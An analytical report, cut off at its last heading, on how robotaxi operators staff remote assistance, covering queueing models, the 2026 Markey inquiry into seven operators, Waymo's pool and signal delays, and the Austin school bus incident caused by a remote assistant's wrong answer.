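One event can also stop several cars together, a more ordinary case that falls between independent requests and a citywide emergency. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fallen tree. The first car to reach it may need assistance, and the cars close behind may need it for the same reason.

In another paper titled *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) worked out how such batches affect staffing. A later version appeared in *Management Science* as *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2025). Their motivating example was look-ahead assistance, an unusual form of remote help. A car that expects trouble sends its current state to a control center, where software simulates many ways the next few seconds could unfold. Each simulated scene goes to a different person, so one car's problem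 creates a batch of jobs. The car receives the library of responses before it needs them.

This arrangement is elaborate because help has to come quickly. In the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, the car's sensors first detected her six seconds before impact, but its software did not determine that emergency braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking, so the car did not brake even then. Hampshire and colleagues argue that people could have used the 4.7 seconds in between if their answers had been ready in advance. A single assistant who had to load the video and understand the scene would probably have been too late. Larger batches make the method safer because they cover more possible futures and let several people check the same one.

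Daw and colleagues analyzed the queue by letting the batch size and the number of assistants grow in proportion. In the limit, the queue behaves like water behind a dam. Each batch raises the level suddenly, and the level then falls smoothly. Below a threshold set by the number of assistants, every job is getting attention and the level falls at a rate proportional to its height. Above the threshold, all the assistants are busy and the level falls at a constant rate. The center needs enough assistants that the level rarely exceeds the threshold, and in their examples the permitted probability of exceeding it was one in a thousand.

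The main result is that the number of assistants must grow in direct proportion to the batch size, but more slowly than the number of batches. Doubling the size of every batch doubles the staff needed, and pooling does not reduce that increase. An operator who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people.

A simple formula in the paper shows why. If every batch contains *n* requests, the variance in the number of busy assistants is (*n* + 1)/2 times the mean, instead of equal to it. For a load of 60, the standard deviation is 7.7 if requests arrive singly and 18 if they arrive in batches of ten. With *β* still at 1.03, the pool needs about 68 assistants for single requests, 79 for batches of ten, and 100 for batches of 50. Daw and colleagues offer this kind of approximation as a guide to intuition and use a more exact method for their own staffing levels.

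The result implies that a robotaxi company needs more additional assistants when it adds cars in a city it already serves than when it adds the same number in a new city. Suppose the fleet served by the pool of 79 assistants, whose requests arrive in batches of ten, doubles in size. If the new cars go to another city, there will be twice as many batches of the same size, and about 147 assistants will be enough. If they go onto the same streets, each fallen tree will stop about twice as many cars, and the pool will need about 157 assistants, almost exactly double. A staffing ratio that worked when a company had few cars in a city could therefore be too optimistic once it has many there.

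Batches of requests reduce the chance of an immediate answer more than they lengthen waits. Suppose 60 of 68 assistants are busy when 30 cars request help together. Eight cars get an answer at once and 22 wait, but the pool completes about two sessions a second, so the last car reaches an assistant in roughly 11 seconds. Daw and colleagues therefore calculated how many assistants are needed for at least part of a batch to start immediately, and how many for all of it to do so. In their model of Phoenix, the first standard required 10.9 times as many assistants as there were requests in the batch, and the second required 12.3 times as many.

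Sessions in a batch may also be similar in length, since a blocked street that is hard to understand keeps every assistant who looks at it busy longer. Daw and colleagues simulated batches with linked session lengths and found that the effect depended on how the lengths were linked. They also cite an earlier study of look-ahead assistance in which the best answers often came from the people who took longest to respond. Pressing assistants to finish quickly during a surge could therefore worsen their advice.

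### The request rate in the early staffing models

Hampshire and colleagues used similar mathematics to estimate staffing for whole cities. They assumed that 10 percent of vehicles were driverless, that each needed help once every 11,000 miles, and that a session took ten minutes. In one version of their model, a vehicle waits in a queue when all the assistants are busy, as in Erlang C. In the other, based on a related formula called Erlang B, the system turns the vehicle away, which suits requests that are useless unless someone answers immediately. The choice of version made little difference for the busiest hour in New York, which required 107 assistants with queueing and 103 without.

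Clustering had a larger effect. When the variance was four times the mean, New York's requirement rose from 103 to 122, or 18 percent, and Phoenix's from 43 to 54, or 26 percent. Hampshire and colleagues called these arrivals "highly bursty", but by the formula for batches, that ratio corresponds to only seven vehicles per event, and one blocked street in a dense robotaxi district could plausibly stop more.

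The request rate is the largest uncertainty in these models. Hampshire and colleagues concluded that one remote worker could replace about 14,840 drivers. They took their rate of one request per 11,000 miles from the disengagement reports that companies file in California. A disengagement occurs when a test car's automated driving system fails or the safety driver has to take over. Many requests for remote assistance involve neither a failure nor a takeover. Cruise reported one disengagement per 5,205 miles in 2018, but one remote session every four to five miles in 2023, more than a thousand times as often.

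Cruise's sessions were much shorter than ten minutes, which offsets part of the difference. But at 22 kilometers an hour, with remote assistance 3 percent of the time, its cars needed more than a hundred times as much human attention per mile as Hampshire and colleagues assumed. At that rate, the 14,840 drivers per remote worker would fall to roughly 100.

Goodall, who also used disengagements, warned that future cars might request help more often than the reports suggested, so he calculated staffing for a wide range of rates. Assuming one-minute sessions, he found that about 4,100 people could support all driving in the United States if cars requested help once every 397 hours, which was Waymo's disengagement rate for 2018. The number rose to about 1.4 million at one request per hour, and Cruise's cars sent roughly three per hour.

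Vogt wrote that with that number at 2 to 4 percent, there was no "huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", since it was useful to have people review some situations. A company can thus choose a high request rate for good reasons, and outsiders cannot infer the rate from how well the cars drive. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry's claims, allowed in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?* that Cruise might be very careful and that the interventions might be minor. He complained that the public had almost no information about how any driverless-car company used its remote staff.

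## What seven operators told the US Senate in 2026

On February 3, 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask for figures like Cruise's (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He asked how often their vehicles open a remote assistance session, what share of sessions change the vehicle's driving plan, and how long a vehicle waits before a person begins to help. He also asked where the assistants work, how long their shifts are, and what staffing ratios company policy sets.

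Markey compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground jointly with the captain and are federally regulated. McNamara, who flew Navy fighters before joining Waymo, rejected the comparison. He wrote that a dispatcher follows a flight from beginning to end, whereas Waymo's assistants see a car only when it sends a request. A regulator could therefore limit a dispatcher's workload by capping the number of assigned flights, but a cap on cars per assistant would do little where a pool of assistants shares the fleet.

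The day after the letters went out, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. All seven companies had answered by March 26, and Markey published his conclusions on March 31.

### Five findings and seven refusals

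*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, has five findings. Every company refused to disclose how often its assistants help. Only Waymo uses assistants overseas, and only Waymo has a substantial share of assistants without a US driver's license. Signal delays differ between companies, and no federal standard sets an acceptable limit. Markey's staff doubted the companies' assurance that vehicles ignore dangerous advice, because a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

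The refusals matter most for staffing, because nobody can calculate an offered load without a request rate. Interiano wrote that the frequency for Aurora's trucks "varies" and that the company was confident in its approach. Nicole DuPuis of May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that the industry has no standard way to count sessions, so the numbers could mislead. Nuro, which develops driving software for other companies' vehicles, cited security, privacy and trade secrets. Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers, and Motional and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, didn't address it directly.

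Markey's staff inferred that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, but the frequency of requests alone doesn't show how well a car drives. A car may drive well and still request confirmation every few miles, or it may never request help because it misses its own mistakes. The refusals still leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company has enough people for an ordinary evening, let alone an emergency.

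### Inside Waymo's pool

Waymo's letter has the most detail on staffing. The roughly 70 assistants on duty work at four centers, one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines. About half of the workforce is in the United States, including all of a senior group called the Event Response Team. Its members handle collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. The other assistants take simpler requests.

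This arrangement is less flexible than a single pool of 70. A senior assistant in Michigan could presumably help with a simple request from anywhere, but an assistant in Manila could not handle a collision. If the people on duty are split between the countries in the same proportion as the whole workforce, the Event Response Team has at most about 35 of them, or one for every 86 cars. Its jobs also take longer than simple requests, since towing a car involves phone calls and waiting. A citywide emergency could therefore occupy all the senior staff while assistants elsewhere were free.

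McNamara wrote that if one center fails, software automatically reassigns its work to another and Waymo can call in more people. How well this works depends on how busy the assistants already are. If each of the four centers had a quarter of the assistants and one center failed, the remaining 52 or so could keep up only if the full pool had been busy less than 75 percent of the time. If both Philippine centers lost their connection, the limit would be 50 percent, assuming the American staff could take every type of request.

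### What the headcount leaves open

The published figures work out to about 43 cars per assistant on duty. Waymo also reported that its fleet drives more than four million miles a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock supply 11,760 assistant-hours a week, so the fleet drives about 340 miles per assistant-hour.

Mileage is a better basis than the number of cars, because a parked car seldom needs an assistant. An assistant who took 30 seconds per session and never paused could finish 120 sessions an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. Unless sessions are shorter, Waymo's cars cannot get help more often than that on average. They could get it much less often, and the table shows the share of time assistants would be busy at each rate.

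| Miles driven per session | 15-second sessions | 30-second sessions | 60-second sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 50% | 100% | Impossible |
| 5 | 28% | 57% | Impossible |
| 10 | 14% | 28% | 57% |
| 50 | 3% | 6% | 11% |

Cruise's cars opened a session about every 4.5 miles in 2023. If Waymo's cars did the same and each session lasted 30 seconds, Waymo's pool would be busy 63 percent of the time, a sensible level for a call center. Waymo's headcount therefore fits a fleet that needs help about as often as Cruise's did. It also fits one that needs help a tenth as often, if Waymo keeps a large reserve or the Event Response Team's long jobs fill most of the working day.

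The real limit is probably lower than one session every 2.8 miles, because demand for taxis varies over the day while Waymo reports roughly the same headcount at any time. If the fleet drives twice its average mileage in the busiest hour, it covers 680 miles per assistant, and 30-second sessions can occur at most once every 5.7 miles. The limit falls further whenever a senior assistant is busy with a tow truck.

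However, the limit applies to sessions that take up a person's time, and cars can send many more requests than the limit allows for sessions. If nine out of ten requests resolved themselves before an assistant opened them, the cars could send one every 0.28 miles without overloading anybody. The same fleet could therefore have ten times as many requests as sessions.

In a footnote, Markey's office cites a 2021 Reuters report in which an anonymous former remote operator for Waymo described intervening about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of test driving in 2020, and the letter calls the discrepancy unexplained. Different definitions could explain much of it, since a car can receive remote help without a disengagement. Thirty interventions in an eight-hour shift is fewer than four an hour, far below the 120 an hour that would fill an assistant's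 time, but the figure is too old and isolated to include in the table.

Waymo published its headcount and fleet size but withheld its "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential. Markey had requested the internal policies that govern remote assistance, including any ratios they set, and a policy ratio differs from the one the published figures give. Dividing 3,000 cars by 70 assistants gives an average for one date, across all hours and including cars in the depot. A policy ratio would show how many cars Waymo allows on the road per assistant, perhaps separately for each city and type of request, and when it adds people. McNamara wrote that the company tracks requests by city and time of day and uses mileage projections to plan its staffing. Those planning figures would show how much reserve Waymo keeps, which can't be determined from the headcount.

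### From advice to direct control

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their assistants cannot drive the vehicles. Tesla lets its assistants drive as a last resort. They can also give advice, change the destination, restart systems, and nudge a car a short distance forward or backward. Karen Steakley wrote in Tesla's letter that if all of these fail, an assistant may take direct control once the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and then drive it at up to 10. Tesla's software first checks the connection and the condition of the car.

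Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a freeway lane next to the shoulder. A member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February, Waymo had used this only in training.

Steakley justified direct control by saying that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. This helps because sending somebody across a city may take half an hour, and advice is useless in the meantime if the car's software won't act on it. But the assistant has to attend to a single car continuously, and the car depends on the quality of the connection while it moves. During a signal delay of 300 milliseconds, a car travels about four feet at 10 miles an hour and about 29 feet at 65, which is a good reason for the speed cap.

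If remote help fails, a Motional vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition, and the company may send nearby field staff. A staffing ratio that counts only remote assistants leaves these workers out, although a street may stay blocked until one of them arrives.

### Shifts, breaks and the speed of answers

Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, four days one week and three the next, because its trucks run around the clock. Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours in their seats, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch, and work no more than five days in a row. Waymo gave examples of nine-hour shifts, such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., that overlap by an hour. Motional and Nuro gave no hours, and Zoox wrote only that its assistants take regular breaks.

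May Mobility has the most specific rest policy. Its assistants get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus a half-hour lunch. In a shift of eight and a quarter hours, they work just under seven hours and have 80 minutes of breaks, so keeping one seat filled takes about 1.2 people. This policy is harder for a small center to follow than for a large one. When one of two assistants takes a break, the center loses half its capacity, while a pool of 70 would lose less than 2 percent. May Mobility has a "relatively small number" of assistants, all in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

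In Waymo's system, an assistant who feels tired can log out, and the software immediately stops sending them requests. This makes it easy to take a break, but fewer people may be logged in than are on shift. A long emergency would tire all the assistants at the same time, when the company would need them most.

Waymo measures its assistants by correctness and handling time, and immediately decertifies anyone who makes a mistake until they complete more training. Motional measures how long it takes to connect to and resolve a request. Measuring speed helps keep the offered load down, but it may also encourage careless answers. Waymo's penalty discourages carelessness, but only works on mistakes that somebody detects. Waymo samples sessions for review and requires every assistant to recertify twice a year.

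### Signal delay and waiting time

The companies gave Senator Edward J. Markey's office the following figures for one-way signal delay, some of them in later correspondence. A dash means that neither the letters nor the office's account of the later correspondence includes a figure.

| Company | Typical delay, in milliseconds | Worst case, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | — | — |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
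| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | — |
| Nuro | 200 | — |
| Tesla | — | — |
| Waymo | 150 from US centers, 250 from the Philippines | — |
| Zoox | — | 333 |

Markey's staff took the spread as evidence that each company sets its own safety threshold. They cited research in which a 300-millisecond delay made remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has found an equivalent limit for remote assistance. There may be no single limit, because a half-second delay can be harmless when an assistant confirms that a lane is closed, but may be long enough to make a report that an intersection is clear wrong.

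The staff also argued that Waymo's figures contradict its claim that physical distance matters less than network structure, since the delay from the Philippines is two-thirds longer than from the US centers, a difference of a tenth of a second. McNamara had pointed out that the centers in Arizona and Michigan have the same delay even though they are more than 1,000 miles apart.

Far longer delays can arise before a session begins. A car that spends ten seconds in a queue waits 40 times as long as a signal takes to arrive from the Philippines. Markey had asked for the average and worst-case time between a vehicle's request and a person starting to deal with it, which includes any time in the queue. The companies that gave numbers supplied the signal's travel time instead, and McNamara added only that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds." Even with that average,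 a few waits could last several minutes.

Markey's staff did not single out this substitution, and his press release refers to variations in "response times," although the published numbers measure only transmission time. Those numbers exclude the time a car waits for an assistant to become available, which can be long even when the connection is fast.

### Fewer cars when staff run short

Zoox was the only company to describe reducing demand for remote assistance. Christopher Nalevanko, its general counsel, wrote that Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are in real time. If necessary, it brings in more assistants, transfers sessions to another center or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

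An operator can't solve the problem by hiring during a crisis, but it can reduce requests for help by taking cars off the road. In the earlier example of 2,000 cars and 68 assistants, each car needed help 3 percent of the time. If that rose to 6 percent, the offered load would double from 60 to 120, and the company would have to cut the fleet to 1,000 cars to bring it back to 60. That would halve the service, but the remaining cars could still get help.

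Reducing the fleet takes time, however. Cars with passengers have to finish their trips first, and driving back to a depot can itself produce requests. The approach suits a forecast storm or a slow rise in workload over an evening, but when traffic signals fail across a city within minutes, many cars may be stuck before the order to withdraw them has any effect. Nalevanko did not say at what level of utilization Zoox acts, and that number would show how much time the company allows itself.

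### Should companies publish how often cars need help?

Motional volunteered in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 percent by 2026, because its vehicles had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. The software has clearly improved at getting around obstacles relative to everything else, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. If interactions of all other kinds stayed constant, the total fell by 89 percent, and Motional could support the same fleet with far fewer people. If the total stayed constant, the other kinds increased more than ninefold, and Motional would need as many people as before.

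Markey's office argues that companies promote their cars as a way to eliminate human error, so the public should know how much those cars depend on humans. Disclosing the number of sessions, their average length and the number of assistants on duty would also let outsiders work out how much demand can rise before the queue grows without limit. Regulators could then identify an understaffed fleet before an emergency occurs.

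McNamara answered that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well the cars perform, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. He also wrote that the rate would show competitors Waymo's engineering progress and plans for growth. His first objection is a good reason not to publish a raw count, but a weaker reason not to answer the rest of Markey's question, which covered the proportion of sessions in which a person's input altered the driving plan. Competitors wouldn't learn how to match a rival from knowing that its cars need help every ten miles, although figures for each city could reveal where the rival is struggling. Cruise published its session rate and staffing ratio in 2023, under pressure from bad publicity.

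DuPuis's objection that the figures aren't comparable is a reason to adopt a common definition. Disengagement reports support her caution, because they led researchers to underestimate how much human attention robotaxis need by a factor of more than a hundred. A federal definition would have to distinguish between requests sent, requests a person opened, and answers that changed what the vehicle did.

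Publication could also change how the cars behave, a risk that none of the seven letters mentions. If the public ranks companies by how seldom their vehicles request help, a company could most easily improve its rank by raising the threshold for sending a request. Some cars would then drive on when they should have waited for an answer. Waymo's cars send requests even in some situations they can handle confidently, and this caution would lower the company's rank.

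Waiting times and stoppages would be safer to publish. A car that stops in a traffic lane for ten minutes counts against its operator whether it sent no request, waited in a queue or received bad advice. The AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, would require companies to report unplanned stoppages along with miles traveled and injuries. Companies could give session rates to a regulator in confidence. McNamara objected to disclosing them without legal protection in a letter that might become public, and Waymo and Aurora offered to talk further with Markey's office.

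### Larger fleets and the federal response

Waymo's fleet has grown by half since the February figures. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on November 30 that the recalls appeared to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. If 70 assistants were still on duty, each would have 64 cars instead of 43. Keeping the February ratio would take about 105 assistants.

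McNamara had written that requests grow more slowly than mileage because the software keeps improving, and that staffing would change accordingly. For 70 people to be no busier with the larger fleet, requests per mile would have to fall by about a third, assuming that each car drives as far as before and sessions stay the same length. DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company intends to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. For the same 70 people to support that fleet, requests per mile would have to fall by 85 percent. At February's ratio of people to vehicles, the fleet would need about 467 people.

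New cities make such a fall harder to achieve. Waymo had reached 15 US cities by August, up from six in February, and its cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In November Waymo also took its cars off freeways nationwide. That probably removed some of the easiest miles from the average, since city streets have more double-parked vans, hand signals and blocked lanes per mile.

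Rides per assistant would understate this workload, because an empty car can still need an assistant or block a street. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September, compared with 400,000 across the country in February. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

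Federal officials have so far responded with guidance and proposals. When Markey published his findings, he asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate. He also promised a bill on assistants' location and qualifications, signal delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). On June 26, NHTSA withdrew a proposed program on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

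The agency took up remote assistance the following month, in the first update of its automated-vehicle guidance since 2017. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described a new public docket for comments on it. The same measures, set out in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. The project to develop a national performance standard will take three years, so Zoox could be running a much larger fleet before one exists.

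Congress has come closest to regulating staffing in the BUILD America 250 Act, a bill on driverless trucks that the House transportation committee approved 62 to 2 in May. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes a clause requiring all remote assistants to be in the United States or its territories. *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* (Cannon, 2026) reports that the bill would also make the Department of Transportation cap how many vehicles one assistant can be responsible for at a time. After the November elections, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) criticized the committee's likely Democratic leader for wanting to use the bill as the starting point for new legislation in 2027. If the cap survives, the department will have to decide which trucks an assistant in a shared pool is responsible for between sessions.

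## A wrong answer from a remote assistant: the school bus case

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. An empty Waymo car coming the other way also stopped and sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The car then drove past the bus while its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.

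This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. In this case an assistant was available but answered wrongly, so the harm a fleet risks depends on how accurate its assistants are as well as how many it has.

### Six vehicles passed the bus

East Oltorf Street has two lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and no divider. The morning was clear and dry. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right before the assistant replied. After the reply, the Waymo car drove on and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

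The NTSB has not said how long the session lasted or what the assistant saw. Waymo's assistants normally have live video that they can rewind. The stop arms were on the side of the bus facing the Waymo car, but the three passing cars drove between the two and may have briefly hidden the arms. A flashing light is also dark for part of each cycle. The assistant may also have seen one driver after another pass the bus and concluded that it wasn't loading. Investigators have not confirmed any of these explanations.

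The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated video. Both seem unlikely. Waymo's staff without US licenses work overseas, and this assistant was in Michigan. The typical delay from there is 0.15 seconds, which could hardly have kept the assistant from seeing stop arms that were still out when the car drove past.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's findings. The agency called its account preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

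### The recall and the violations that followed

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months, at first because of a software fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and that a software release in August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users will do. After the release, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and moved off while its signals were still active. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17 so that staying stopped for the bus took priority.

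The January 12 incident had a different immediate cause. The car stopped and stayed stopped until a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The recall changed the car's software, and a software update cannot make an assistant's answer correct.

Waymo also tested its software with the Austin district's buses in December, but the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Another followed on January 14, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB later added a March 25 incident to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*).

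In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo said it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026), although schools were closed for part of that time.

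NHTSA will try to determine what caused the later incidents. The NTSB's account describes a wrong answer only for January 12, so nobody outside Waymo and the two agencies can tell whether remote assistants caused more than one violation.

### Advice that a vehicle can check

All seven companies that answered Markey said that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, but their wording differed. McNamara wrote that Waymo's cars are designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. The Austin incident doesn't contradict that statement, because the assistant suggested no path. Nalevanko of Zoox gave a broader assurance that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality," which requires the vehicle to perceive the situation correctly. The Austin incident does contradict this assurance if it is applied to Waymo's car.

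Motional's example of unsafe advice is a suggested path with an object in it. The vehicle can catch this mistake because its sensors can detect the object independently of the assistant. A vehicle that asks for help because it can't interpret what it sees has no such independent check. To reject the assistant's "No" in Austin, the car would have needed to be confident that the bus's signals were active, and then it would have had little reason to ask.

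Many answers are partly checkable:

| Advice | What the vehicle can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Take this path around the parked van | Whether anyone is in the path or about to enter it | Whether the maneuver is legal there |
| The cones close the left lane | Where the cones are | What the road crew meant by them |
| The object ahead is only a shadow | Very little, if the advice makes the software ignore the object | Whether the road is clear |
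| The bus's signals are off | Whether the bus or any visible person is moving | Whether the car must stay stopped |

Waymo argued in the recall report that its cars can still detect and avoid people while passing a stopped bus. That protects only people the sensors can detect in time, and drivers have to stop for a school bus partly because a child may step out from behind it. Education Week (2026) reported that on January 23 a Waymo car struck a girl as she ran across a street to her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. No report links that collision to remote assistance, but it shows that collision avoidance is a poor substitute for staying stopped near children.

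### How far one answer should count

A vehicle that can't check an answer can still treat it as evidence instead of as an instruction. Let *q* be the probability, by the software's own estimate, that the bus's signals are active. Let *e* be the probability that an assistant who looks at active signals answers "No." If assistants almost never make the opposite mistake, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

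*qe* / (*qe* + 1 − *q*).

Suppose the software estimates a 50 percent chance that the bus is active, and assistants miss one active bus in 100. If the assistant says the bus is not active, the chance that it is active is still about 1 percent. If passing an active bus is a thousand times as harmful as waiting needlessly, the car should move only when that chance is below 0.1 percent, so it should stay where it is.

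If the software initially estimates a 99 percent probability that the signals are active, a "No" lowers it only to about 50 percent. Software that weighed answers this way would overrule an assistant when the car's evidence was strong. The NTSB has not described how Waymo's software weighs an answer against its own estimate, but on January 12 a single "No" was enough for the car to move.

### Why accuracy may fall when people are scarce

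Nothing published shows that Waymo was short of staff that morning. Several pressures could still make wrong answers more common in a busy pool.

Waymo scores assistants on handling time as well as correctness. An assistant has to watch a flashing light for at least a full cycle, and rewinding the video takes even longer. When other vehicles are waiting, the assistant has a reason to answer based on the first frame. An assistant who joins after the scene has begun may also see only a stationary yellow vehicle with traffic going around it, whereas a driver approaching the bus sees it slow down, switch on its lights and open its door.

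The cautious threshold for sending requests adds another pressure, because it fills the queue with harmless cases. According to Education Week, Waymo said its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose the signals are active in only one of every 100 questions about a bus. An assistant who answered "No" every time without looking would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every bus with active signals. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them.

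Assistants are at risk of deferring to the machine mainly where the vehicle proposes a plan for them to approve, as at Motional and May Mobility. Deference doesn't explain Austin well, because the car had stopped for the bus, and an assistant who trusted its behavior would have answered "Yes." A different kind of trust could matter there if assistants take less care over an answer because they believe the vehicle will reject unsafe advice, while the vehicle relies on that answer because it cannot assess the scene itself.

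### No company has published an error rate

None of the seven letters to Markey gives an error rate for remote assistants. McNamara reported that the testing organization TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's best practice. The letter describes a review of training, procedures and daily operations, but does not give the share of answers that were correct. May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into training simulations, and Tesla audits a random sample of help requests, but neither company reported the results.

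Markey had also asked companies to report every crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance contributed. Motional said it had no such crashes or near misses. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential, five weeks after the Austin incident and two weeks before the NTSB described the incident. May Mobility and Zoox pointed to the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA, but those reports need not include a wrong answer that causes no crash. The Austin bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, but few other places where a robotaxi might receive bad advice have a camera that would record the mistake.

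Even a low error rate would produce regular mistakes in a large fleet. If 3,000 vehicles each had one session an hour, around the clock, and assistants were wrong once in 10,000 sessions, they would give about seven wrong answers a day. Most would probably be harmless. A separate error rate for dangerous cases would therefore be more useful than an overall rate, in which a few missed stop arms would barely show among thousands of correct answers about parked buses.

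A company could measure this by mixing recordings of active buses into its assistants' ordinary work, without telling them which requests were real. Waymo already uses recorded events in training. One test for every 50 real sessions would add about 2 percent to the offered load and show assistants dangerous cases more often.

### The staff time that safer answers would take

Waymo already certifies its assistants by task, so the Austin assistant should have been certified for the question. Stricter certification might help, but it divides the pool of assistants. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 5,000 school buses a week, all within 20 hours of school runs, and each encounter produces a 30-second session. Those sessions would keep about two assistants busy during those hours. A separate group of specialists would need five people to keep the share of requests that wait at around 6 percent, by the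 Erlang C formula. Those five would be busy only 40 percent of the time. They could take other requests between bus questions, but then some would be unavailable when a bus question arrived.

Getting a second opinion on every session would double the offered load, which few pools could absorb. Getting one only for school buses would, on the same assumptions, occupy about two more of Waymo's 70 assistants during school runs. It would take less of their time if the company confirmed only "No" answers, since a wrong "Yes" just keeps the car waiting.

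The benefit of a second assistant depends on whether the two make independent mistakes. In the example above, two independent "No" answers would lower the probability that the signals are active from 50 percent to about 0.01 percent, well under the threshold for moving. But both would be watching the same video, and if the second repeated the first one's mistake half the time, the probability would be about 0.5 percent and the car should still wait. Hiding the first answer from the second assistant and showing them an earlier part of the recording or another camera angle should help more than just adding another person.

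A car that can't tell whether a school bus's signals are on could stay stopped by default until its sensors detect the bus driving away or its software is confident that the signals are off. This would take no staff time at first, but a car waiting for a parked bus to leave could block a lane for hours. If the car asked two assistants for help after, say, two minutes, it would need people only for the buses that don't move. If both assistants were busy, the car would keep waiting, so a staff shortage would cause a delay instead of a hurried answer.

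An operator can apply the same caution to a whole fleet. Before the January incident, Austin ISD, the city's school district, demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This would have eliminated the risk, and the requests about school buses, during those hours, but Waymo could not have served riders during either rush hour. Waymo refused and said its updated software handled school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The car on East Oltorf Street passed the bus during the morning hours that the district had asked Waymo to avoid.

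## Staffing ratios set by regulators: China, with Germany and California

The Austin school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road, but a transport regulator can require a minimum number of remote staff for vehicles running without a driver, as China's Ministry of Transport did in 2023. Germany instead specifies what remote staff must do, and California regulates their training and how quickly they answer the emergency services.

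### China's limit of three taxis per person

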